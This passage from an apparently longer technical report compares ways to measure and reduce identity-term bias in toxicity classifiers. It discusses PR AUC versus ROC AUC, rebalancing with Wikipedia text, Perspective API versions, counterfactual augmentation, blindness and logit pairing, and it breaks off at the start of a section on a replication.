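The last row assumes that the classifier catches 70% of the toxic comments about gay people, as it does for toxic comments in general. Among the comments about gay people that it flags, the share that are harmless falls from nearly two thirds before the change to about a quarter afterwards. Overall precision rises by 1.8 percentage points, which a careful reader might notice but could easily attribute to a slightly better model.

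The same figures can hide a loss for the group. If its true positive rate also dropped from 70% to 50%, the classifier would miss another 35 attacks on gay people. Overall precision would still be 77.0%, well above its starting value, and overall recall would fall only from 70.0% to 69.6%.

### When PR AUC is the more sensitive measure

Precision responds more than the false positive rate in this example because toxic comments are rare. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, show that precision depends on the true and false positive rates and on the proportion of positives, here the share π of comments that are toxic:

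precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If half of the 100,000 comments were toxic, the same fall in the false positive rate, from 2.0% to 1.8%, would raise precision by only 0.3 points.

The position of an error in the ranking matters as well. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two measures in a common form. Let t be the score of a random toxic comment, FPR(t) the share of non-toxic comments that score above it, and F(t) the share of all comments that do. Then:

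ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of FPR(t) / F(t)

The difference that depends on the model is that PR AUC divides by F(t). F(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers PR AUC a lot, while ROC AUC counts a false positive the same at any score.

Among the ten invented comments, "I am a gay man" scores 0.90, one place above a toxic comment at 0.85, and "My Muslim neighbours are hosting a dinner" scores 0.60, one place above a toxic comment at 0.40. Swapping the scores in either pair corrects one of the 24 comparisons and raises ROC AUC from 0.83 to 0.88. Swapping the first pair raises PR AUC from 0.77 to 0.85, but swapping the second raises it only to 0.80.

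PR AUC should therefore be more sensitive than ROC AUC to harmless identity mentions with very high scores, such as "Some people are gay" at 0.98, but it is less sensitive to attacks that the classifier ranks very low. If the toxic comment at 0.40 dropped to the bottom of the list, ROC AUC would fall by 0.17 and PR AUC by only 0.07. A study that reports only PR AUC could understate the harm when augmentation makes a classifier score attacks on a group too low.

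PR AUC is also hard to compare between groups because it depends on the share of toxic comments in each. A classifier that assigns scores at random has an expected PR AUC equal to that share, which in Civil Comments is about 0.28 for comments about gay and lesbian people and 0.14 for comments about women. *SubROC* (2025), which presents a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier does badly, shows that this dependence skews comparisons. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends reporting the share of positives next to the score. This helps readers interpret the score but doesn't make two groups comparable. Richardson and colleagues found that neither subtracting the random baseline nor dividing by it removes the effect of that share.

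PR AUC also depends on the software used to compute it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular tools on the predictions of one classifier and got six different PR AUCs, from 0.416 to 0.684. The tools differ in how they join the points of the curve and how they treat tied scores. That classifier gave only yes-or-no answers, which produce about as many ties as possible, so the discrepancy should be smaller for a toxicity classifier with finely graded scores. A language model that answers only "toxic" or "not toxic" would have the same problem as the classifier in the study. The 1.8% fall in PR AUC that Sturman and colleagues report is meaningful only as a comparison made with one tool on one test set.

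### Whether PR AUC favours groups with more positives

McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule, which many researchers learn, that PR AUC is the right measure when positives are rare. They found 424 papers that state the rule, of which 167 cite no source for it and another 135 cite only works that don't state it. Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case for precision-recall curves in 2015, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They used simulated classifiers, some of which did well at the top of the ranking and some badly.

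Their more serious objection concerns fairness. PR AUC gives more weight to corrections at the top of the ranking, so it favours whichever group has the most high-scoring examples, usually the group with the most positives. They prove this in a limiting case with two groups, where the model is perfectly calibrated on the group with fewer positives and that group's rate of positives shrinks towards zero. The probability then approaches 1 that the single swap of neighbouring examples that would raise PR AUC the most involves two examples from the other group. Someone who picks models by PR AUC would then keep choosing improvements for that group alone.

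McDermott and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. At each step, they tried 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the best. Selecting by overall ROC AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by overall PR AUC improved it within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group.

The evidence from real data is weaker. It comes from decision-tree models trained on four standard datasets, covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital records, with groups compared by sex and by race. Where the groups had similar rates of positives, the results were mixed. The tendency of PR AUC to favour the group with more positives grew with the difference in rates (a rank correlation of 0.905), but none of the datasets had a difference close to the fivefold one in the simulation.

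Selecting toxicity classifiers by PR AUC might favour the groups that people attack most often, because comments about them have the highest toxicity rates. For example, it might favour comments about gay people over comments about women. The toxicity rates of those two groups differ by a factor of about two, and McDermott and colleagues found mild or mixed effects in that range. Their groups were also equal in size, whereas comments about gay people make up well under a tenth of Civil Comments on any estimate. Their theorem covers mistakes within the favoured group, but much of the damage from identity terms comes from mistakes across groups, such as ranking a harmless comment about gay people as more toxic than an insult aimed at somebody else. The danger exists in principle, but nobody has shown that it affects toxicity classifiers.

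No one appears to have published a direct rebuttal. Richardson and colleagues reached a similar view of class imbalance in the same year, and answered Saito and Rehmsmeier by pointing out that the area can be computed under only the left end of the ROC curve, for instance up to a false positive rate of 10%. This measures performance at the top of the ranking without depending on how rare positives are, but it still pools all the groups, so it can also hide what happens to a small group. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) agrees with them and says that there are no grounds for calling ROC AUC misleading.

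Other papers still prefer PR AUC. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, recommends it after finding that the two measures often rank methods differently on imbalanced data. That disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is right. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) gives a better reason. Its screening tool for a rare heart condition acts on the top of the ranked list, so the paper selects models by PR AUC, the measure most sensitive to errors there, and also reports ROC AUC.

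The same reasoning applies to a site that automatically deletes the highest-scoring comments. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR AUC where false positives are especially harmful, but only if fairness between groups isn't a concern. In automatic moderation, false positives are harmful and fairness between groups matters, so their advice doesn't settle whether to use ROC AUC or PR AUC. It is better to report both and to measure each group separately.

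### What a claim of "no loss of quality" has to include

An overall score from one training run is a poor guide to how a model treats each group, because training the same model again can change the results for a group considerably. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), Baldini, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned 14 pretrained language models to detect toxic comments and varied the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layers. They compared comments that mention a topic such as religion with all other comments, and measured the gap as the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. For one large model trained on HateXplain, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on toxic and on harmless text) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while the gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

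A researcher who trained that model once without augmentation and once with it could see the gap fall by almost two thirds through luck alone. On the much larger Jigsaw dataset, the gap varied by at most about 0.05, which is still as large as some improvements researchers hope to detect. Baldini and colleagues also found that on the Jigsaw data the gap generally kept shrinking as they added training comments, even after accuracy levelled off. Researchers therefore need to compare an augmented model with one that received the same number of extra ordinary comments.

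Confidence intervals from a single training run don't capture this variation. The usual method, the bootstrap, resamples only the test set, so it measures how much the results depend on which test examples were drawn. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recognition model six times with different seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rates, results varied 2.7 times as widely across the six runs as a single run's bootstrap interval indicated. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) also found that when the training sample for COMPAS changed, overall error stayed similar but subgroup error rates differed greatly. A credible report gives the mean and spread over several runs for every group measure as well as for the overall AUC.

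The group measures should include BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and subgroup AUC for each identity, since a gain in one can accompany a loss in another. Broad categories are not enough, because they can hide differences between identities. When Baldini and colleagues trained BERT on the Jigsaw data, the gap was 0.18 for comments mentioning any religion, but 0.06 for those mentioning Jewish people and 0.20 for Muslims. Existing software such as *meval* (2025) computes measures and curves for each group with bootstrap intervals, so this adds only modest work once the comments have identity labels.

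Group AUCs still don't reflect the threshold a site uses. If augmentation lowers every score without changing the order, the AUCs stay the same, but a site with a fixed threshold flags fewer comments. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that each group's AUC is an average over possible thresholds, weighted by where that group's scores lie, so two groups' AUCs weight the thresholds differently even when a site applies the same one to everybody. It proposes comparing groups by subtracting each group's false positive rate from its true positive rate at the threshold the site uses. In the example of 100,000 comments, the result before augmentation is 0.20 for comments about gay people (70% minus 50%) and 0.68 for all comments. Reporting the two rates separately is safer, because the difference can stay the same when one rate improves and the other gets worse.

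Developers often don't know what threshold will be used because, as Sturman and colleagues note, companies set their own for each use. Developers can report each group's error rates at several plausible thresholds. It also helps to compare the old and new models twice, once at the same threshold and once at thresholds where both flag the same share of all comments. If a group's false positive rate falls only in the first comparison, the new model may just be flagging fewer comments overall.

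## Adding real non-toxic text that contains the identity terms

Dixon and colleagues attributed their classifier's bias to a shortage of harmless comments containing words like "gay". The most direct remedy is rebalancing, which means adding real non-toxic text that contains an identity term until comments with that term are toxic at the same rate as the rest of the training data. The existing comments, their labels and the network's design stay the same. Most of the evidence for the method dates from 2017 to 2020 and comes from networks older and smaller than today's.

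### How much text to add

From their handwritten list of 51 identity terms, Dixon and colleagues picked out the ones that were most over-represented in toxic comments. They then added enough harmless examples of each to bring its toxicity rate into line. If N training comments contain a term, T of those are toxic, and π is the target rate, the number of harmless examples to add is:

n = T/π − N

They did not publish the number added for each term, but their frequencies give a rough idea. With π at 9.6%, the rate for the whole dataset:

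| Term | Comments containing it | Toxic ones | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 640 | 370 | 3,200 |
| homosexual | 260 | 100 | 770 |
| queer | 80 | 40 | 310 |
| muslim | 130 | 25 | 130 |

The first three terms alone need about 4,300 examples, and Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 in total. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the published frequencies are rounded, one passage can contain several terms, and this calculation ignores text length. Still, they suggest that well over half of the added text was meant to correct the data for a single word.

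Dixon and colleagues took the new text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic. Harmless comments containing the terms would have matched the rest of the data more closely, but the shortage of such comments was the original problem, and finding and labelling more could have been prohibitively expensive. To check their assumption, they labelled 1,000 examples and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 additions would be mislabelled. Even an error rate of 1.2%, near the top of the plausible range for a sample of that size, would add only about 55 wrong labels to a training set of more than 130,000 examples.

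The check covers only the labels, not the style of the text. An article might mention a gay rights organisation founded in 1969, while a commenter might write "I am a gay man". A network could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose but still treat it as a sign of toxicity everywhere else.

### Why length matters

Dixon and colleagues sorted comments into length buckets and balanced each term within each bucket, because toxic comments tend to be short and the convolutional networks they used are sensitive to length.

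Balancing only a term's overall toxicity rate can leave the bias in place for short comments. Suppose a term appears in 100 short comments, 70 of them toxic, and in 100 long comments, 10 of them toxic, and the target is 10% at both lengths. Overall, 80 of the 200 comments are toxic, so reaching 10% takes 600 non-toxic additions. If all 600 are long, the overall rate is exactly 10%, but 70% of the short comments containing the term are still toxic. The network can fit those labels by giving a high score to any short comment that contains the term, which is the mistake it was making before. Balancing each length bucket separately also takes 600 additions, but all of them have to be short.

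### The experiment on Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues trained three versions of the same convolutional network. The baseline used the 127,820 labelled Talk Page comments, the rebalanced version added the 4,620 selected passages, and a control added 4,620 passages chosen from Wikipedia articles at random. They trained each version ten times and averaged the AUCs:

| Measure | Baseline | Rebalanced | Random control |
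|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, general test set | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| ROC AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Equality difference, pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

Lower equality differences mean more even results across terms. Rebalancing cut the false positive equality difference by 29% and the false negative one by 16%, so most of the unevenness remained. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reprints the baseline figures as 7.413 and 3.673, which fits the reading that the original figures are totals over ten runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before rebalancing and 11 points from it afterward.

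The control is the best part of the design. Both enlarged training sets have the same number of examples, the same slightly lower share of toxic ones (about 9.3%), and the same amount of encyclopedic prose. If any of those had caused the improvement, the control would have improved too, but it got slightly worse on every measure. The improvement must therefore come from the choice of passages. However, Dixon and colleagues chose the control passages at random, apparently without matching their length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the identity terms from the effect of adding text of the right length.

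They concluded that rebalancing did not compromise overall quality because general AUC fell by only 0.001, which is smaller than the sampling error. Only about 160 of the 31,866 test comments contain "gay", so general AUC would have barely changed however the model scored them. The result does rule out serious damage to performance on the other comments. They did not report PR AUC, which is more sensitive.

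Adding only harmless examples could teach the classifier to treat "gay" as a sign that a comment is non-toxic, and so to miss attacks. The fall in the false negative equality difference is some reassurance, but this metric measures only how much the false negative rate varies between terms. It would not change if the classifier missed 5% more of the attacks on every group. The higher AUC on the templates is better evidence that the classifier could still tell toxic from non-toxic sentences.

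Another problem is that the test templates contain the same terms that Dixon and colleagues balanced. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, object that this overlap inevitably improves results on template sentences, which they call a somewhat unfair advantage. They were promoting a rival method that needs no list, but the objection is sound, because a gain on "gay" in a template doesn't show whether the classifier improves for groups missing from the list.

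### The same method on a larger dataset

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Civil Comments, mainly as a baseline for their own method. They used a one-layer LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward) and again averaged ten runs. They added 15,249 real comments, labelled by human raters, from the Wikipedia Talk Page data.

| Measure | Baseline | Rebalanced |
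|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, original test set | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| ROC AUC, template sentences | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| False positive equality difference | 3.088 | 0.180 |
| False negative equality difference | 3.317 | 3.111 |

The false positive difference fell by 94%, far more than in the original experiment. Across 50 terms, the typical deviation fell from about 6 percentage points to 0.4. The change in false negatives was not statistically significant, as one might expect from a method that targets false positives.

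Why it worked so much better is unclear. Comments from discussion pages are closer in style to the rest of Civil Comments than encyclopedia articles are, and there were three times as many of them. But the baseline was also much better, and a template AUC of 0.993 suggests the test had become easy. Zhang and colleagues didn't report group results on real comments, so their results don't show whether the improvement carried over.

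### Two versions of Perspective

Jigsaw used rebalancing in its commercial product, Perspective API, which allowed a test outside the laboratory. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of the API's toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, with TOXICITY@6, the latest version in 2019, which Jigsaw had built using rebalancing. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose steeply for the worst-affected terms. This metric falls when harmless sentences that mention a group score higher for toxicity than insults that don't. The table also gives the negative average equality gap, which is above zero when harmless sentences with the term tend to score higher than other harmless sentences.

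| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

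In version 6, a harmless sentence containing "gay" usually scored below an insult, which was a real improvement. But a gap of 0.47 means that it still scored higher than 97% of harmless sentences without the word, down from 98%. For "bisexual", "queer" and "black", the gap grew. A site with a low threshold would still have flagged harmless sentences with these words more often than other harmless sentences.

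The template results show no sign that the newer version missed more attacks. Its BNSP AUC, which measures that error, was at least 0.98 for all 20 terms that Borkan and colleagues list. The lowest score in version 1 was 0.94, for "straight", and it rose to 0.98.

The improvement was smaller on real comments. In Civil Comments, version 6 did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. The gains were concentrated in short comments, where the skew had been worst and Jigsaw had added most of the new text. For example, harmless short comments about gay and lesbian people received lower scores, further from those of toxic ones. Jigsaw had added no text for the groups whose results did not improve, including Black and Asian people.

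Comparing two releases of a product gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Jigsaw could have changed other things between the first version and the sixth, and there was no version with random additions. The pattern of improvement partly makes up for this. The model improved only where text was added, as one would expect if rebalancing were responsible, whereas a generally better model should also have improved on long comments and on comments about Black people.

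### What a word list misses

The method added no text about Black people, although they were among the groups with the strongest bias towards high scores on real comments. This shows a weakness in how it chooses terms. In the Talk Page data, "black" is only slightly more common in toxic comments than overall, so it doesn't stand out, probably because the word also describes cars, coats and holes. Those harmless uses lower its toxicity rate without teaching the classifier anything about people. Dixon and colleagues named "white" and "black" as words that their method could not yet handle well.

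Klu and Sethi (2023), working at Google, tried to fix this in *TIDE* with a much larger vocabulary of 15,123 identity terms. They also built a tool that labels the identity groups mentioned in a text and can optionally check whether a word like "black" describes a person. On a test portion of Civil Comments, searching for strings of letters produced 24,665 false reports of a race, nationality or ethnicity. Matching whole words cut that to 4,523. Adding a check for words that refer to people cut it to 2,764 but raised the number of missed mentions from 27 to 586.

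Klu and Sethi then repeated the rebalancing experiment on Civil Comments with snippets of Wikipedia articles, choosing them once with their own labels and once with Dixon and colleagues' keyword list. The labels covered more terms and made toxicity rates in the training data more even. The resulting classifier also performed more evenly across groups on template sentences, but worse overall. Klu and Sethi show these results in a chart without giving the figures, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. Still, the results show that better balance can come with lower overall performance, since more equal AUCs can mean that the strong groups got worse.

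### Changing the number of toxic comments too

Dixon and colleagues added only non-toxic text, but Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) changed the amounts of both toxic and non-toxic text in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, a Stanford project. They divided Civil Comments into four groups, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity. They then built a training set with 50,000 comments in each group by repeating or dropping comments and generating paraphrases of sentences they had written themselves. Half of the new training set was toxic, compared with about 8% of the original data.

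Their best model was a small network that used word frequencies. Its results on the unaltered test set, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Measure | Original training set | Rebalanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate, comments mentioning an identity | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| False positive rate, other comments | 0.01 | 0.06 |
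| False negative rate, comments mentioning an identity | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| False negative rate, other comments | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Reichert and colleagues concluded that the bias had decreased, because the false positive rate for identity comments went from three times the rate for other comments to less than twice. But the absolute gap between the two rates widened from 2 percentage points to 5, and the classifier wrongly flagged identity comments nearly four times as often as before. Only the gap in missed toxic comments shrank both as a ratio and in percentage points.

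The rise in AUC is also doubtful. The printed error rates and the AUC of 0.76 can't both be right as usually defined, because a model that caught at least 92% of toxic comments while flagging at most 3% of harmless ones would have an AUC of roughly 0.9 or more. The figures are consistent if the error rates are shares of all comments in each group and the AUC was computed from the model's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores. An AUC computed that way is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Training on data that is half toxic makes a model that rarely flags anything flag more, which raises this average even if the model ranks comments no better.

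Their step-by-step results are more informative. Reichert and colleagues changed one kind of comment at a time, in batches of 10,000. They reduced the numbers of harmless comments and increased the numbers of toxic ones:

| Change to the training set | ROC AUC | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmless comments mentioning an identity | rose | widened slightly | narrowed slightly |
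| Fewer other harmless comments | rose | narrowed marginally | widened marginally |
| More toxic comments mentioning an identity | rose sharply | closed at 10,000 comments, then widened | narrowed substantially |
| More other toxic comments | rose | narrowed | stayed about the same |

The first row shows the reverse of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Removing harmless identity comments widened the false positive gap, which agrees with their finding that adding such text narrows it, but AUC still rose. In the third row, a network trained without any toxic comments about identity groups had the lowest AUC. Adding such comments helped it catch attacks on those groups, but after the first 10,000 it also produced a growing excess of false alarms.

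Reichert and colleagues also tested their best model against Perspective on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity, and assumed that none were toxic. Perspective flagged 10.3% and their model flagged 6.9%. Perspective's mistakes included tweets condemning white supremacist terrorism and commemorating victims of the Holocaust. Reichert's model did not flag those, but it did flag good wishes for Ramadan and for Israel's Independence Day, probably because its training data had few comments about religion. The test doesn't measure how well either model catches toxic tweets, and a model that flags very little will always do well on harmless ones. It does indicate that Perspective was still wrongly flagging harmless text with identity terms after Jigsaw began rebalancing. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color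 and gays as "toxic"* reported the same fault in a later test of the live service, and noted that The New York Times had run a similar experiment and alerted its human moderators to the results.

### Pretrained models

A few thousand Wikipedia passages might add little to a model such as BERT, because its pretraining already includes a great deal of ordinary prose. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by fine-tuning the same transformer on toxic comments with the added passages, without them, and with random passages instead. The available results are indirect and mixed.

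The closest comparison comes from Attanasio and colleagues, who collected results on Italian tweets labelled for misogyny. One of the models was a multilingual BERT that a Jigsaw team trained in 2020 with added Wikipedia text. Its weighted F1 (an average over hateful and harmless text) was 47.0 on template sentences, compared with 39.7 for a BERT without the additions, and 79.9 on real tweets, compared with 81.6. Jigsaw's model also had different pretraining, which may account for either the moderate gain on templates or the small loss on tweets. Random guessing would score about 50 on the templates, so neither model had learned much that applied to them.

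Attanasio and colleagues also report a case where adding text hurt performance. Nozza had earlier trained a small classifier on top of a pretrained sentence encoder to find misogyny in English tweets, then added non-hateful tweets from another collection. The added tweets made the classifier label fewer template sentences hateful without making it better at distinguishing hateful sentences from non-hateful ones. AUC on the templates was at chance both before (0.498) and after (0.503), while F1 for hateful sentences fell from 51 to 29. Since half of the templates are hateful, a model at chance has a precision of about 50%, so those F1 values correspond to recall falling from roughly 53% to 21%.

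Training data about identity groups still seems to matter for transformers. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019) compared a BERT model trained on comments that target identity groups with one trained without them. Both had an overall AUC above 0.93, but the second model did worse on comments about specific groups. Omitting such comments from the training data is therefore not a substitute for balancing them.

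Jigsaw kept the method when it moved to transformers. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual model that reads text byte by byte, and reports using the augmentation techniques from Jigsaw's earlier work. The model was tested on about two million template sentences in 12 languages. Most group AUCs were above 0.7, but for words meaning "homosexual" in Korean and Japanese, BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower. This means that harmless sentences with those words outscored toxic sentences without them at least half the time, much as in the first English version. The results show that augmentation was not sufficient to remove the bias, but they don't show how much it helped, because Lees and colleagues did not train a version without it.

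### The closure of Perspective API

The multilingual model launched in December 2021 for ten new languages, while the languages Perspective already supported kept their existing models for the time being. Perspective is now in its final weeks. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits after February. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

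Outside researchers will then be unable to test the largest deployment of rebalancing. They can still repeat the original experiment, because Dixon and colleagues released their code and the Talk Page data is public. Jigsaw offers no direct migration support, so sites that relied on Perspective will have to find a replacement themselves and check how it scores harmless comments about each group.

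## Swapping identity terms in training sentences

Rebalancing depends on finding enough real, harmless text about each group. Counterfactual augmentation avoids that search by reusing comments that human raters have already labelled. A program copies a training comment, replaces the identity term with another, and gives the copy the original's label. The copies take little effort to make, and they address the bias directly, because a classifier trained on "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" with the same label is less likely to score the two sentences differently.

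### Making the copies

The procedure has four steps:

1. Search each training comment for a term from a fixed list.
2. Choose one or more replacements, either from the whole list or only from terms of the same kind, such as one religion for another.
3. Write a copy of the comment for each replacement, with the original label.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train as usual.

Most researchers keep the original comment alongside the copies with swapped identity terms. *FairLangProc* (2025) describes a software package that offers both this two-sided version and a one-sided version, which discards the original.

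The number of copies varies widely with the swapping method. With a list of 35 terms, "I am a gay man" becomes two training examples if the program adds one random variant, and 35 if it adds them all, including odd ones such as "I am a lesbian man". Bauer and colleagues started with 2,649 Dutch posts that contained a listed term. They got 20,393 copies when they swapped terms only within the same category and part of speech, and 49,104 under a looser rule.

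Dixon and colleagues' word counts give an idea of what swapping does to the data. Suppose the list has seven of their terms: "gay", "queer", "homosexual", "muslim", "black", "atheist" and "heterosexual". About 2,030 of the 127,820 Wikipedia training comments contain one of them, if we ignore comments that contain two. For five of the terms, the share of comments that are toxic would change like this:

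| Term | Original data | One random copy per comment | Every possible copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 58% | 47% | 31% |
| homosexual | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| muslim | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| black | 11% | 18% | 31% |
| heterosexual | 6% | 29% | 31% |

If the program adds every copy, all the terms appear in the same sentences and so have the same toxicity rate. If it adds one copy per comment, the rates still range from 18% to 47%.

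Neither version brings the rates down to the dataset's overall 9.6%, which is the goal of rebalancing. Swapping averages the rates across groups, so "heterosexual" now appears in abuse that people had aimed at gay people. The resulting data doesn't train a classifier to score one group above another, but it still trains it to score comments that mention any group above those that mention none.

### Blank tokens and logit pairing

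Researchers usually compare augmentation with two other methods that need the same list of terms. The simpler one, blindness, replaces every listed term with a single blank token. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become the same input, so the CTF gap (the average change in score when one term replaces another) is zero by design.

Blindness replaces identity terms with a blank token, but only the terms on a list. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which still differ after blanking because "church" and "temple" remain. The classifier also learns to associate the blank token with toxicity, because the token replaces every listed term, including those that appear mostly in abuse.

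Logit pairing keeps the comments as they are and adds a penalty to the training loss. A logit is the classifier's raw output, which can be any number. The sigmoid function σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so f(x) = σ(g(x)), where g(x) is the logit for comment x. The full loss is:

Loss = Σₓ J(f(x), y) + λ · Σₓ average over x′ in Φ(x) of |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary loss for a comment with label y, Φ(x) is the set of swapped copies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, Garg and colleagues estimated the average from one randomly chosen copy.

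The baseline classifier gives "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. These scores correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. With λ = 1, the penalty for this pair is 7.8, twice the ordinary loss of 3.9 for giving a harmless sentence a score of 0.98. With λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.39.

A network can reduce the penalty by ignoring identity terms, as intended. It can also do so by giving similar scores to all comments that contain those terms, toxic or not, which causes it to miss abuse.

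Google distributes logit pairing as a ready-made tool. A tutorial from TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, deletes terms instead of swapping them, pairing "I am a gay man" with "I am a man". Deleting a gender-related term changed the classifier's decision on about 13% of comments about women and 14% of those about men before training with the penalty, and on about 1.3% and 1.4% afterwards. According to the tutorial, the list of terms should not include slurs, since a sentence with a slur should score as more toxic than the same sentence without it.

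### The original comparison

Garg and colleagues tested all three methods on 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments. They took 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues, used 35 for training, and held out 15 to check whether any benefit extended to other terms. All the models were convolutional networks, and each result is the average of ten training runs.

They measured ROC AUC on Wikipedia comments, where every method scored between 0.962 and 0.964. They measured the gaps on template sentences and on a private set of comments from another forum, where identity terms are more common:

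| Measure | Baseline | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | Logit pairing, λ = 1 | Logit pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF gap, real non-toxic comments | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| CTF gap, non-toxic templates | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.082 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| CTF gap, real toxic comments | 0.241 | 0.000 | 0.155 | 0.165 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| CTF gap, toxic templates | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
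| CTF gap, real non-toxic comments, held-out terms | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Difference in true negative rate between terms | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Difference in true positive rate between terms | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

Augmentation did little for the harmless comments it was meant to help. It cut the CTF gap by 9% on real harmless comments but raised it by 26% on those made from templates. The score for "Some people are gay" fell only from 0.98 to 0.82, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it.

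The method worked better on toxic text, where it cut the gap by 36% on real comments and 64% on templates. A smaller gap is not always better, since some toxic comments are toxic only because of the group they name, and their swapped copies should score lower.

Logit pairing with λ = 5 gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.14, and the versions for straight, Jewish and Muslim people scored 0.13 or 0.14. Blindness scored all four at exactly 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have treated the groups equally by wrongly flagging all four sentences, including the one about straight people, which the baseline had scored at 0.02. The blank token that blindness substitutes for identity terms scored 0.54 on its own. The logit pairing model gave single identity terms an average score of 0.12, so it had learned to treat them as mostly harmless as well as interchangeable.

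Little of the benefit extended to the held-out terms. The best result, with λ = 5, cut the gap for those terms by only 16%, compared with almost 99% for the training terms. Anyone using these methods therefore needs a list of identity terms that covers the groups people discuss on the site.

The two kinds of error moved in opposite directions. Among comments that contained a training term, the methods that reduced the CTF gap flagged fewer harmless comments but also caught fewer toxic ones. Logit pairing with λ = 1 halved the difference in true negative rates between terms, but widened the difference in true positive rates from 0.082 to 0.104. Augmentation narrowed the first and left the second almost unchanged, at 0.083. (Garg and colleagues describe that as an improvement, though it is very slightly worse than the baseline.)

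The researchers compared the λ = 5 model with the baseline on toxic comments containing identity terms, to find out which ones the classifier now missed. The new model missed 83 that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that at least one swapped version would deserve a different label.

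Such comments account for about a third of the loss (27 of 83 toxic comments), though Garg and colleagues conclude that they account for a large part of it. Without them, the model would still have lost 56 toxic comments and gained 20, so most of the loss has some other cause. One possible cause is a penalty strong enough to flatten the scores of all identity comments. The analysis covers only logit pairing, and there is no matching count for augmentation.

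The nearly constant AUC doesn't reflect the lost true positives, because the Wikipedia test comments rarely mention identity.

### A replication with more copies

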